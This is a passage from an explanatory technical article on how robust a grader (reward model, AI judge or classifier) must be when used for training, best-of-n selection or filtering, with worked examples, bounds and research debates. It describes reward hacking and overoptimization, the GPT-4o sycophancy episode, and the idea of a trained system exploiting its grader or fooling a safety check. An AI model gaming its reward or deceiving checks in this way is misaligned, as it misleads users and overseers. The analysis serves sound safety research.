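# How robust a grader must be when it is used for training, for selection or for filtering

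## One grader, three uses

A grader is a learned model that scores or approves the outputs of another AI system. Developers rely on graders where no exact check exists and human reviewers are too slow and too expensive to read every output. For example, no simple program can determine whether an answer to a customer is helpful and honest. Graders are sometimes wrong, and how much a wrong score matters depends on how the developer uses it. A developer can use the same grader to train a system, to pick the best of several drafts, or to block bad answers before anyone reads them.

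### How developers build a grader

Graders take three common forms. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model that reads the answer and written instructions and returns a rating or a verdict. A trained classifier returns the probability that an answer belongs to some category, such as "breaks company policy". The forms overlap enough for one test to cover several of them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such test. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one right answer and three wrong ones. The best reward model scored 84.1 out of 100, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 79.5.

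Most reward models learn from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual recipe. The developer takes a pretrained language model, removes its final output layer and puts in its place a layer that outputs one number. Reviewers read pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then adjusts the model until its scores predict the reviewers' choices according to the Bradley-Terry model:

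P(reviewer picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that reviewers will split evenly between them. If one leads by two points, it predicts that reviewers will pick the leader 88 percent of the time. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to every answer's score would not change the fit. A developer who wants a fixed pass mark therefore needs other data to set it.

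A classifier learns from labels on single answers, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", rather than from comparisons. An AI judge needs no such training, and some developers use its verdicts in place of human comparisons to train a reward model. This is much cheaper, but Liu and colleagues warn that the judge's biases can distort the result.

### A grader that over-rewards confidence

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about orders and refunds, and trains a reward model on its reviewers' comparisons of answers. The reviewers could not check every fact, and when in doubt they tended to pick the answer that sounded sure. The scores therefore rise with both correctness and a confident tone. The false answer "Your refund will arrive on Tuesday" outscores the true answer "Refunds usually take five to ten days, but I would need to check your order".

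The company is invented, but the flaw is well documented. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models consistently scored an answer higher when it came with a high confidence rating than when the same answer came with a low one, whether the answer was good or bad. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found the same fault in newer graders. It tested five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers. This lowered the rate at which the models ranked the correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one by 22.6 percentage points on average. One of the five, the Skywork model that led the *RewardBench 2* table, ranked the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5 percent of the time on grade-school mathematics.

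For all three uses, suppose that one in fifty of the chatbot's answers is wrong but stated with complete confidence, and that the grader scores these answers above all others. Such answers are an exploit, meaning a type of bad output that the grader systematically scores highly, so that optimization can favour it. The base generator is the chatbot before the grader has influenced it. True quality is what the company wants the grader to measure, which here is whether the customer got a good answer. Even the company can only estimate it.

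### Training

In training, the grader's scores change the generator itself.

1. Sample: the chatbot writes answers to a batch of customers' questions.
2. Score: the grader rates each answer.
3. Update: the training algorithm changes the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. Repeat with the changed chatbot.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this loop for ChatGPT, with reward signals from several sources. The loop is a form of reinforcement learning, and it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the grader is trained on human comparisons.

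In the example, the early rounds probably help, since correct answers also score well. But each round makes confident wrong answers a little more common, so the next round samples and rewards more of them. The chatbot also loses its hedges, including those customers needed. Leng and colleagues saw a similar shift in real models. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer, models trained with RLHF gave mostly high ratings, while the pre-RLHF versions gave a wider range.

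Reinforcement learning uses only the scores. The algorithm receives a 7 for one answer and a 4 for another, but no information about which change of wording would have earned an 8. An exploit has to appear among the samples before training can reward it.

A grader is itself a neural network, however, so a developer can compute its gradient as well as its score. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the output would raise the score fastest, and the developer can use it to adjust the generator's weights. This works most directly for images, whose pixels can change by small amounts. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced a method of this type called DRaFT, argues that reinforcement learning discards useful information when a gradient is available. DRaFT also reached high scores faster than reinforcement learning on an image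 generator, according to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025). Text is harder because words can't change by small amounts. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives this as the reason for treating its grader's score as a reinforcement-learning reward. A gradient can lead the generator towards an exploit it has never produced, so an exploit's rarity among ordinary outputs gives less protection.

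### Best-of-n

Best-of-n leaves the generator's weights alone and uses the grader to choose.

1. Sample n answers to the same question from the base generator.
2. Score all of them.
3. Send the customer the answer with the highest score.

If the company sets n to 16, the chance that at least one of the sixteen drafts is a confidently worded wrong answer is about 28 percent. The grader picks such an answer whenever there is one, so the fault now affects about 28 percent of customers, up from 2 percent. But best-of-n can only return something that the base generator wrote. If the chatbot produced such answers once in a million drafts, sixteen draws would hardly ever include one.

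### Filtering

A deployment filter uses the grader once per answer.

1. The base generator writes one answer.
2. The grader scores it.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the system blocks the answer and the customer gets a standard message or a human agent. Otherwise the answer goes out unchanged.

A false accept is a bad output that the grader approves or scores highly, and a false reject is a good output that it blocks or scores low. Suppose the chatbot writes 10,000 answers a day, of which 600 are wrong: the 200 assured ones and 400 others. The filter passes all 200 of the assured ones and 20 of the others, for a total of 220 false accepts. It also blocks 300 good answers, mostly hedged ones, which are false rejects. The share of wrong answers among those that customers receive falls from 6 percent to about 2.4 percent. The share of assured wrong answers rises from 2 percent to 2.1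 percent, only because the filter has removed other answers. A higher threshold would catch more of the ordinary mistakes, but it would also block more good answers and still pass the assured wrong ones.

All this assumes that a blocked answer stays blocked. If the system draws again until something passes, blocking turns into a kind of selection.

In best-of-n selection, a false reject does little harm as long as another good draft remains, but a single false accept can make a bad draft the final answer. In training, both mistakes have lasting effects, because the chatbot learns to produce what the grader wrongly rewards and to avoid what it wrongly punishes.

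### Goodhart's law and optimization pressure

The failure in the example is a case of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Tone was a passable clue to quality while nobody was selecting for it. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

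The law applies to prompts as well as to weights and samples. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an automatic procedure kept revising a prompt to satisfy an AI judge. One revision adopted the judge's vocabulary, which raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The system's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, did not change.

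Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure shifts outputs towards those the grader scores highly. A filter applies little pressure if its threshold is well below most scores. In best-of-n, the pressure grows with n, and in training it accumulates over the rounds. Researchers often measure how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the base generator's with the KL divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more frequent each output has become, averaged over the new system's outputs. Its unit is the nat, and a value of zero means that the distribution hasn't changed. Many developers subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training to keep the model near its starting point.

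That penalty limits the distance of a move but not its direction. Wahi constructs a case with three possible outputs in which a move of 0.280 nats narrows the gap between score and true quality, while a move of 0.013 nats widens it, because the smaller move goes towards the output that the grader overrates. Some errors do no harm at any distance. For example, a grader that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n picks the same winner. But the same error would make a filter with a fixed threshold accept some answers it should reject.

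### What a test on ordinary outputs can miss

The usual test of a grader measures average-case accuracy, which is how often the grader is right on ordinary outputs of the base generator. Robustness is how accurate it remains on outputs that a procedure favoured because the grader scores them highly. A second example from Wahi, with five possible outputs and two flawed graders, shows how much average-case accuracy and robustness can differ.

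| Output | Share of base outputs | True quality | Score from grader A | Score from grader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

By these numbers, when the graders compare pairs of different outputs drawn from the base generator, grader B picks the better one only about 21 percent of the time, because it overrates the most common output. Any test would expose this. Grader A is right about 94 percent of the time, and its mistakes all involve outputs d and e, which together make up 4 percent of what the generator produces.

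When grader A picks the best of n outputs, average true quality rises from 0.31 with a single output to 0.68 at best-of-8. It then falls, dropping below 0.31 by best-of-100 and approaching 0.10 as output e is picked more often. The stage where true quality falls while the grader's score keeps rising is called overoptimization. A filter using the same grader with a threshold of 0.4 would block output a, raise average true quality to 0.62 and leave output e as 1 percent of what passes.

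Real tests can also miss a grader's bias. When Fein and colleagues removed the bias against hedged answers from their five graders, average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* stayed at 70.1 percent. Leng and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between their original and corrected graders on an ordinary test without confidence ratings. A company choosing its grader by either test would have had no reason to prefer the corrected one.

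Ordinary accuracy is still useful, but it is a better guide to how a grader will perform in selection than in training. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the *RewardBench 2* score and the quality of best-of-16 answers. The score was much less predictive in training runs with 17 reward models. Graders that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, and some top scorers did badly when they came from a different base model than the one being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect some difference between the two uses. It proves that a grader that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, yet can do worse than a less accurate grader in reinforcement learning. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how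 far apart they are.

Testing the finished system as well as the grader helps only if the test measures something that the reward left out. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Its training had included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem and that the ratings had probably amplified it, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, but none of the pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy.

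An accuracy figure therefore isn't enough to show whether a grader is safe to use for training, selection or filtering. For each use, what a developer most needs to know about the grader's remaining errors is how rare they must be among the base generator's outputs, and how hard for the procedure to reach.

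## Theory: how much each use multiplies a grader's errors

An output's density ratio is how many times more frequent it is after the developer uses the grader than before. If an exploit makes up one in 10,000 of the base generator's outputs and has a density ratio of 50, it will make up one in 200 of the final outputs. Filtering, best-of-n and training each have a maximum density ratio. To find a base rate that is low enough, a developer can divide the exploit rate they can accept in the final outputs by this maximum.

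### The largest density ratio for each use

A filter removes some outputs and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose that it passes a share P(pass) of the base generator's outputs. The shares of what remains must again add up to 100 percent, so every output that passes becomes more frequent by the same factor:

density ratio of a passing output = 1 / P(pass)

The chatbot's filter passed 9,320 of 10,000 answers, which gives a factor of 1.07. The factor is large only when the filter is strict. If a filter passes 1 percent of outputs and the system draws again until something passes, an exploit can become 100 times as frequent.

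In best-of-n, an output can win only if it is among the n drafts, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. The density ratio therefore cannot exceed n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability when no two outputs have the same score. Let F be the share of base outputs that score no higher than a given output, and F⁻ the share that score strictly lower:

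P(best-of-n returns the output) = F^n − (F⁻)^n

The first term is the chance that no draft scores higher than the output. Subtracting the chance that every draft scores lower leaves the cases in which the output wins. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) splits the resulting density ratio into a penalty for low rank, F^(n−1), and a factor between 1 and n. The ratio comes close to n only for a rare output at the very top of the ranking. A rare output in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less frequent under best-of-16.

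Training needs a longer derivation. The usual objective, as Liu and colleagues state it, is the average score minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the starting model. Call the multiple β. It is the price, in points of score, of each nat of movement. Let p(y) be the base probability of an output y, r(y) its score, and Z the average of e^(r/β) over the base generator's outputs. Now define the distribution

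q(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

For any distribution π that training might produce, writing out the KL divergences gives

average score − β × KL(π from p) = β log Z − β × KL(π from q)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The objective is therefore highest when π equals q. At this optimum, an output's density ratio is e^(r(y)/β) / Z. Since Z is an average of terms no smaller than e^(lowest score/β), the ratio cannot exceed

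e^(score range / β)

where the score range is the highest score minus the lowest. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, gives the same result for pairs: training multiplies the relative frequency of two outputs by e^(score difference/β). The exponential is what sets training apart. Doubling n doubles the ceiling for best-of-n, while halving β squares the ceiling for training.

### How rare an exploit must be

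Suppose a company tolerates an exploit in at most 1 percent of final outputs, and the exploit always gets the top score. Let p be the share of base outputs that contain the exploit.

- **Filter that passes 90 percent.** The final share is p / 0.9. Keeping it below 0.01 requires p below 0.009, or 9 in 1,000.
- **Best-of-16.** The exploit wins whenever it appears among the drafts, so its final share is 1 − (1 − p)^16. Keeping this below 0.01 requires p below 1 − 0.99^(1/16) = 0.00063, or about 6 in 10,000.
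- **Training with a score advantage of 10β.** Assume that all other outputs have the same score and the exploit scores 10β higher. Training multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^10, which is 22,026. The final odds may be at most 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.0101, so the base odds may be at most 0.0101 / 22,026 = 0.00000046, or about 5 in 10 million.

These limits also determine how much testing a developer needs. The last column shows how many base outputs someone would have to read for a 95 percent chance of seeing an exploit that occurs exactly at the limit.

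| Use | Largest density ratio | Highest acceptable base rate | Outputs to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter passing 90% | 1.11 | 9 in 1,000 | about 330 |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 6 in 10,000 | about 4,800 |
| Training, advantage 10β | 22,026 | 5 in 10 million | about 6.5 million |

A reviewer could read enough outputs to check the filter in a few days. Training would require far too much reading to do by hand, and a test set of ordinary outputs would have to be enormous to contain even one example of the error. The chatbot's confident wrong answers make up 2 percent of base outputs, which exceeds all three limits. Under the training assumptions, they would become 99.8 percent of its answers.

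The acceptable base rate for training depends heavily on β. If β is 0.1, an advantage of 10β is one point of score, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that reviewers prefer a response with a one-point lead 73 percent of the time. Doubling β to 0.2 makes the same one-point advantage equal to 5β and raises the acceptable base rate to about 7 in 100,000. At an advantage of 2β, the acceptable rate is 1.4 in 1,000, which is higher than the rate for best-of-16. Training requires a lower base rate than best-of-16 only when the exploit's advantage is more than about 2.8β, where e^(advantage/β) reaches 16.

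The example is also pessimistic because no good output in it scores as high as the exploit. If a tenth of base outputs are good and get the same top score as the exploit, Z is at least a tenth of e^(top score/β). The exploit's density ratio then cannot exceed 10, however small β is.

### KL divergence and average error

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of each output's density ratio over all final outputs. Every output that passes a filter has the same ratio, so the KL divergence for a filter is exactly −log P(pass), or 0.105 nats if 90 percent of outputs pass.

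For best-of-n, researchers long calculated the KL divergence with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.84 nats at n = 16. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound and can be far from the true value. In their example, a generator has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n is small enough that the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the drafts, which is normal for long texts.

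In the training example, the KL divergence at the 1 percent limit is only 0.09 nats. This is less than for the filter, although the acceptable base rates differ by a factor of nearly 20,000. KL can be this small because it weights each log ratio by the output's final share. An exploit that has become about 22,000 times more frequent has a log ratio of 10, but at 1 percent of outputs it contributes only 0.1 to the average. The KL divergence can therefore be small even when a rare output has a very large density ratio.

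It does limit how much the grader's average error can grow, provided that the errors are well behaved. Let the error be the score minus true quality. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a bound on rewards that applies equally to errors. It requires them to be sub-Gaussian on base outputs, which roughly means that large values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

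growth in average error ≤ σ√(2 × KL)

If all errors lie in an interval of width M, σ can be at most M/2 and the bound becomes

growth in average error ≤ M√(KL/2)

which is the form that Wahi uses. The two limits are 0.46σ and 0.23M for the filter, and 1.92σ and 0.96M for best-of-16. Since an average within an interval of width M can't rise by more than M in any case, the bounded version is useless beyond 2 nats, a point that the best-of-n formula passes at n = 20. A sharper calculation by Mroueh, which bounds how much probability best-of-n can move, brings the figure for best-of-16 down to 0.78M.

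Developers more often know a grader's root-mean-square error on base outputs, which is the square root of the average squared error. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality connects this to the density ratio:

average size of error afterwards ≤ √(average squared density ratio on base outputs) × root-mean-square error before

The multiplier is 1.05 for the filter, at most 2.9 for best-of-16 and 14.8 for the training example. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a closely related coefficient as its amplification factor for reward-model error. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that such a factor can be arbitrarily large even when both the score and true quality are bounded.

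*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a result that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable true quality by an amount that grows roughly as √(n × mean squared error). Yet the grader scores the best-of-n output above an ordinary one with probability n/(n + 1), which is 94 percent at n = 16. A high win rate by the grader's own scores is therefore no evidence that the shortfall is small.

### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty

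The σ√(2 × KL) bound fails when large errors are too common, and a KL penalty can then fail completely. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a grader's scores on base outputs are heavy-tailed, some distribution of outputs has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base generator.

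The proof raises the combined probability of all outputs that score above some high level t to c/t, for a fixed number c. These outputs score at least t, so the average score rises by about c or more, whatever the value of t. The resulting KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × log(1 / base chance of exceeding t). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

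Numbers make the difference clear. Suppose that the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and set c to 10.

- With t at 1,000, the developer's system produces such outputs 1 percent of the time. The average score rises by about 15, at a cost of 0.15 nats.
- With t at 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000 times. The average again rises by about 15, but the cost is only 0.0003 nats.

If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the same construction would raise the average by about 10 and require a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either level. Extreme scores would then be so rare that making them more frequent would require a large divergence.

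A heavy tail in the scores is harmful when it comes from the grader's error and true quality has a light tail. Any distribution close to the base generator must then have nearly the same average quality, so a huge gain in score consists of error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The score range has no upper limit, so e^(score range/β) puts no ceiling on the density ratio. Z is also infinite, and the training objective has no optimum.

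A strict filter can also fail when the grader's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues study the outputs that score above a threshold as that threshold rises. If error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the outputs that pass falls back to the base generator's average, because the highest scores come almost entirely from large errors. If errors are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the outputs that pass grows without limit.

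How much this matters depends on how real graders behave. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the Starling 7B-alpha reward model and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A model that produced the best of these sequences 1 percent of the time would diverge from the original model by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about that grader, although no search could cover the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. A developer can also cap the scores, which removes the heavy tail but hides real differences in quality above the cap.

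Light tails don't guarantee safety either, because the favourable results also assume that error is independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues expect to be false in practice. They construct a case in which quality is normally distributed and the grader makes errors only on middling outputs, not on very good or very bad ones. These errors are normally distributed, with mean zero and twice the standard deviation of quality. As the threshold rises, the average quality of what passes levels off instead of growing without limit, because middling outputs with lucky errors eventually become a more common source of extreme scores than excellent outputs. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as the base average, but their assumptions put it at the top of the middling range, one standard deviation higher.

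Best-of-n is more robust, because its density ratio cannot exceed n whatever the scores are. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the tails of the scores fall like e^(−t^θ) with θ below 1, the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). For θ = 1/2 this bound is (log n)^2, which grows faster than with light tails but is still finite for any given n.

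Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty in training with a Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give more weight to large density ratios. The family ranges from KL to the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Under a fixed Rényi budget and the same assumption about tails, the average score is bounded. With the order-2 divergence, an output's density ratio in the best distribution grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, whereas under a KL penalty it would grow exponentially.

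### How repeated selection becomes training

The ceiling of n applies to a single round of selection. A developer can also train the generator to imitate its own best-of-n outputs, then apply best-of-n to the new generator. If imitation is perfect, k rounds of this give exactly the distribution of best-of-n^k from the original generator. To see why, let F be the share of the original generator's outputs that score at or below some level. After one round the share is F^n, since all n drafts must fall at or below that level. After two rounds it is (F^n)^n, and after k rounds it is F^(n^k). Sessa and colleagues use this fact in a training method that repeats a small best-of-n against a reference model that is updated during training.

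Ten rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to best-of-1,048,576. The acceptable base rate for the exploit falls to about 1 in 100 million, and the KL bound rises to 12.9 nats. An exploit with a base rate of 1 in a million would make up 0.1 percent of outputs after five rounds, 6 percent after eight, 65 percent after ten and 98 percent after eleven. A developer who checked the outputs after five rounds would see little reason for concern.

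Selection by people has the same effect. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model users who pick one of K generated images. The chosen images then become training data for the next generator. Each round multiplies an image's density by less than K. When K is very large, t rounds give the same distribution as training with a KL penalty of β = 1/t. If the generator trains only on these images, it ends up producing only the images with the highest reward. Adding original data at every round keeps the drift bounded.

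A KL penalty offers less protection if its reference model changes during training. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) notes that when each update is penalized only for moving away from a recent version of the model, the updates add up and concentrate outputs on whatever the grader scores highest. If an exploit has an advantage of 1β in each round, one round multiplies its odds by 2.7 and ten rounds multiply them by 22,026, as in the example with an advantage of 10β. Updating the reference model more slowly delays this but does not prevent it.

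With a fixed filter, by contrast, only the first round changes the distribution of outputs. If a developer retrains the generator to imitate the outputs that pass, all its new outputs pass the same filter, so the total density ratio stays at 1 / P(pass) however many rounds follow.

Perfect imitation is a strong assumption. A round of 10,000 questions with four drafts each has only about a 4 percent chance of including an exploit whose base rate is one in a million. If the exploit never appears, the generator cannot copy it. But a model can generalize from what it copies. A chatbot that imitates confident right answers may become more likely to give confident wrong ones.

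### Where the simple ranking fails

The ceilings suggest that filters need the least robust grader, best-of-n needs a more robust one, and training needs the most robust. Wahi examines the idea behind such rankings by treating each method as the set of output distributions it can reach within a budget. A method's exposure is the largest amount by which average score exceeds average true quality for any distribution in its set.

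If a method can reach every distribution that another can, its largest gap is at least as big. If the gap at a given KL distance has a known upper limit that grows with distance, a method that cannot move as far has a lower limit. But a lower limit does not mean a smaller gap, as Wahi shows with the three-output example. The outputs are equally likely and all have a true quality of 0, but the grader scores the second 1 and the others 0, so the gap between average score and true quality starts at 0.33.

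- One method can stay at the base distribution or move to shares of 70, 15 and 15 percent. The move covers 0.280 nats and reduces the gap to 0.15.
- The other can stay at the base distribution or move to 33.3, 40 and 26.7 percent. The move covers only 0.013 nats and increases the gap to 0.40.

The nearer method is therefore more exploitable, even though its largest density ratio is also smaller (1.2 against 2.1). Ranking the methods' exploitability by either distance or largest density ratio would put them in the wrong order.

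Wahi's five-output example shows the same for more realistic methods. Grader A overrates outputs d and e, which are rare, while grader B overrates output a, which makes up half of all base outputs. The table compares four uses of each grader. The average true quality before either grader is used is 0.31. The prompt method, a simple stand-in for revising a prompt, can shift the outputs in only one direction and by a limited amount. All the figures follow from the probabilities and scores that Wahi specifies.

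| Use of the grader | True quality, grader A | Density ratio of e | True quality, grader B | Density ratio of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with threshold 0.6 | 0.79 | 5.0 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.63 | 15.4 | 0.00 | 2.0 |
| Prompt method, full budget | 0.60 | 21.6 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| Training with β = 0.05 | 0.40 | 66.7 | 0.09 | 1.8 |

The simple ranking holds for grader A. The filter does best, and training increases the probability of the worst output by the largest factor. Training would have done better with a larger β, because true quality peaks at about 0.67 as β decreases, then falls to 0.40.

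With grader B, every use makes the outputs worse than they would be without a grader. Training does less damage than best-of-16 or the prompt method, and even the filter lowers quality by almost a third. No density ratio exceeds 2, because an output that makes up half the total can at most double its share. Density ratios are therefore a useful guide to rare errors, but a common error can do great harm even when its density ratio is low.

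Pass-or-fail graders are another exception. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) considers training in which every accepted output scores 1 and every other output scores 0. For a given prompt, the penalized optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, so the proportion of exploits among them stays the same for any β. An exploit can become at most 1 / P(pass) times more frequent, and the same limit applies to filtering and to pass-or-fail selection.

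The result holds for each prompt separately, but the proportion of exploits among all accepted outputs can still change. Suppose a generator's outputs pass 90 percent of the time on an easy prompt and 1 percent of the time on a hard one, and exploits make up 1 percent of accepted outputs on the easy prompt and 50 percent on the hard one. Before training, exploits make up 1.5 percent of all accepted outputs, because few of those come from the hard prompt. Strong training makes nearly every output pass on both prompts, which raises the overall proportion to 25.5 percent. *Wrong the Same Way* shows that this kind of increase occurs whenever exploits are more common on prompts with low pass rates.

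### What the ceilings assume

Every ceiling is a worst case in which an exploit has the highest possible score. The ceiling for training also assumes that almost all other outputs have the lowest. In the five-output example with grader A and β = 0.05, e^(score range/β) is 485 million. The actual density ratio of output e is 67, because outputs c and d also score well and take much of the probability. The ratio could not exceed 200, because e has a base rate of 0.5 percent and its probability cannot exceed 100 percent.

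A ceiling on density ratios also does not show whether true quality will rise or fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-n and several related methods, average true quality either moves in one direction as optimization increases or reverses exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Which of these happens depends on how true quality varies with the score and cannot be determined from n alone. In the five-output example, true quality under best-of-n rises and then falls with grader A, and falls from the start with grader B.

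The ceilings also depend on conditions that a developer may not meet. For a filter, the base generator's outputs must stay as they were when the developer measured them. A user who rewrites a request until something harmful passes changes those outputs, and so changes the exploit's base rate. For best-of-n, the drafts must be independent. For training, the KL penalty must refer to the original generator throughout. Developers also have to measure the KL divergence, because they can't tell from β alone how far a real run has moved the generator from the original.

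Training may also stop well short of its optimum. The formula for q(y) describes the best possible solution to the objective, but Khalaf and colleagues note that sampling from it exactly is impractical for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible continuation. Reinforcement learning approaches that solution through the outputs the generator happens to produce. If an exploit has a base rate of 5 in 10 million and its probability has not yet changed, a run that samples a million outputs has only about a 40 percent chance of producing it. An exploit that can develop gradually is easier to reach. If slightly overconfident answers already score a little higher, training can make them more common and then reward more extreme versions, even if the most extreme were almost absent from the original outputs.

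## Arguments over whether training needs a fully robust grader

Strong training can make an exploit thousands of times more common, but only if the generator produces the exploit at some point during training. Researchers disagree about how much protection that condition gives. Some expect a system trained against a grader to find the grader's errors eventually, so they think training is safe only with a very robust grader. Others point out that the grader never scores most possible outputs during training, and conclude that its errors on those outputs do no harm. The main arguments date from 2022 and 2023 and rest more on reasoning about how training works than on experiments.

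### Incentive and ability to exploit a grader

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, makes the case for concern in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most proposals for making an AI system safe use a helper system, such as a grader, to train or check the main one. Gleave argues that the risk depends on the main system's incentive and ability to exploit the helper.

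The main system has the strongest incentive to fool the helper when the helper's output is its training signal, because fooling the helper then earns reward directly. Its ability to do so depends on how much computing power it can use to find an exploit and how much information it has about the helper. It may have only general information about how the helper works, be able to submit inputs and see the results, or have the helper's code and weights. A chatbot in reinforcement learning can submit inputs and see results, since the grader scores every answer it samples. Gradient methods such as DRaFT also use the grader's weights.

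Gleave rates five approaches on this basis and calls the ratings subjective.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them alone) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning (the system copies human demonstrations) | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
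| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification (an imitator consults copies of itself, and a new system learns from the result) | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools (tests and inspections that give no training signal) | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings depend more on incentive than on ability. A system that consults copies of itself knows their weaknesses well, but it does better by avoiding questions that would make them fail. Reinforcement learning gets the highest rating despite having only medium ability, because exploiting the grader is part of what training rewards. Imitation learning rewards only resemblance to the demonstrations, but Gleave expects its performance to level off at about the human level.

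The table has no row for best-of-n or for a deployment filter. Neither use rewards the base generator for fooling the grader, but best-of-n favours any draft that fools it. A filter on a fixed generator is closer to an auditing tool.

Gleave warns that some pressure reaches auditing tools anyway. If a developer uses a tool's verdict to decide whether to abort a training run or change its settings, the surviving runs will include some that the tool passed by mistake. Researchers overfit to a test set in the same way when they consult it too often. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes 5 percent of unsafe models, and a developer whose method always produces unsafe models keeps changing the settings and trying again. If the test's errors are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the first ten models passes.

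A single check at the end avoids this repetition. A system with long-term goals might still try to fool the check if it understood its situation. Gleave thinks the system would find this difficult, because it would know only part of the check's design and could not learn by trial and error.

Gleave's case also assumes that graders have errors worth exploiting. One piece of evidence is an attack on the Go program KataGo. The attackers trained an adversary with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97 percent of its games against a version that plays at a superhuman level. The result shows that a very capable system can have serious weaknesses. It doesn't show how often ordinary training would find them, because the attackers trained their adversary solely to beat KataGo, while a chatbot's training usually includes a KL penalty and other rewards.

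In 2023 Gleave estimated a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrived, and a 35 percent chance that they would never solve it. He therefore favoured work on training methods that stay safe even when the helper is exploitable.

### Searching for high grades and learning from grades

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner is just as doubtful that anyone can build a fully robust grader, but argues that nobody needs one. His argument depends on the difference between an agent that searches for high grades and one that has merely learned from them.

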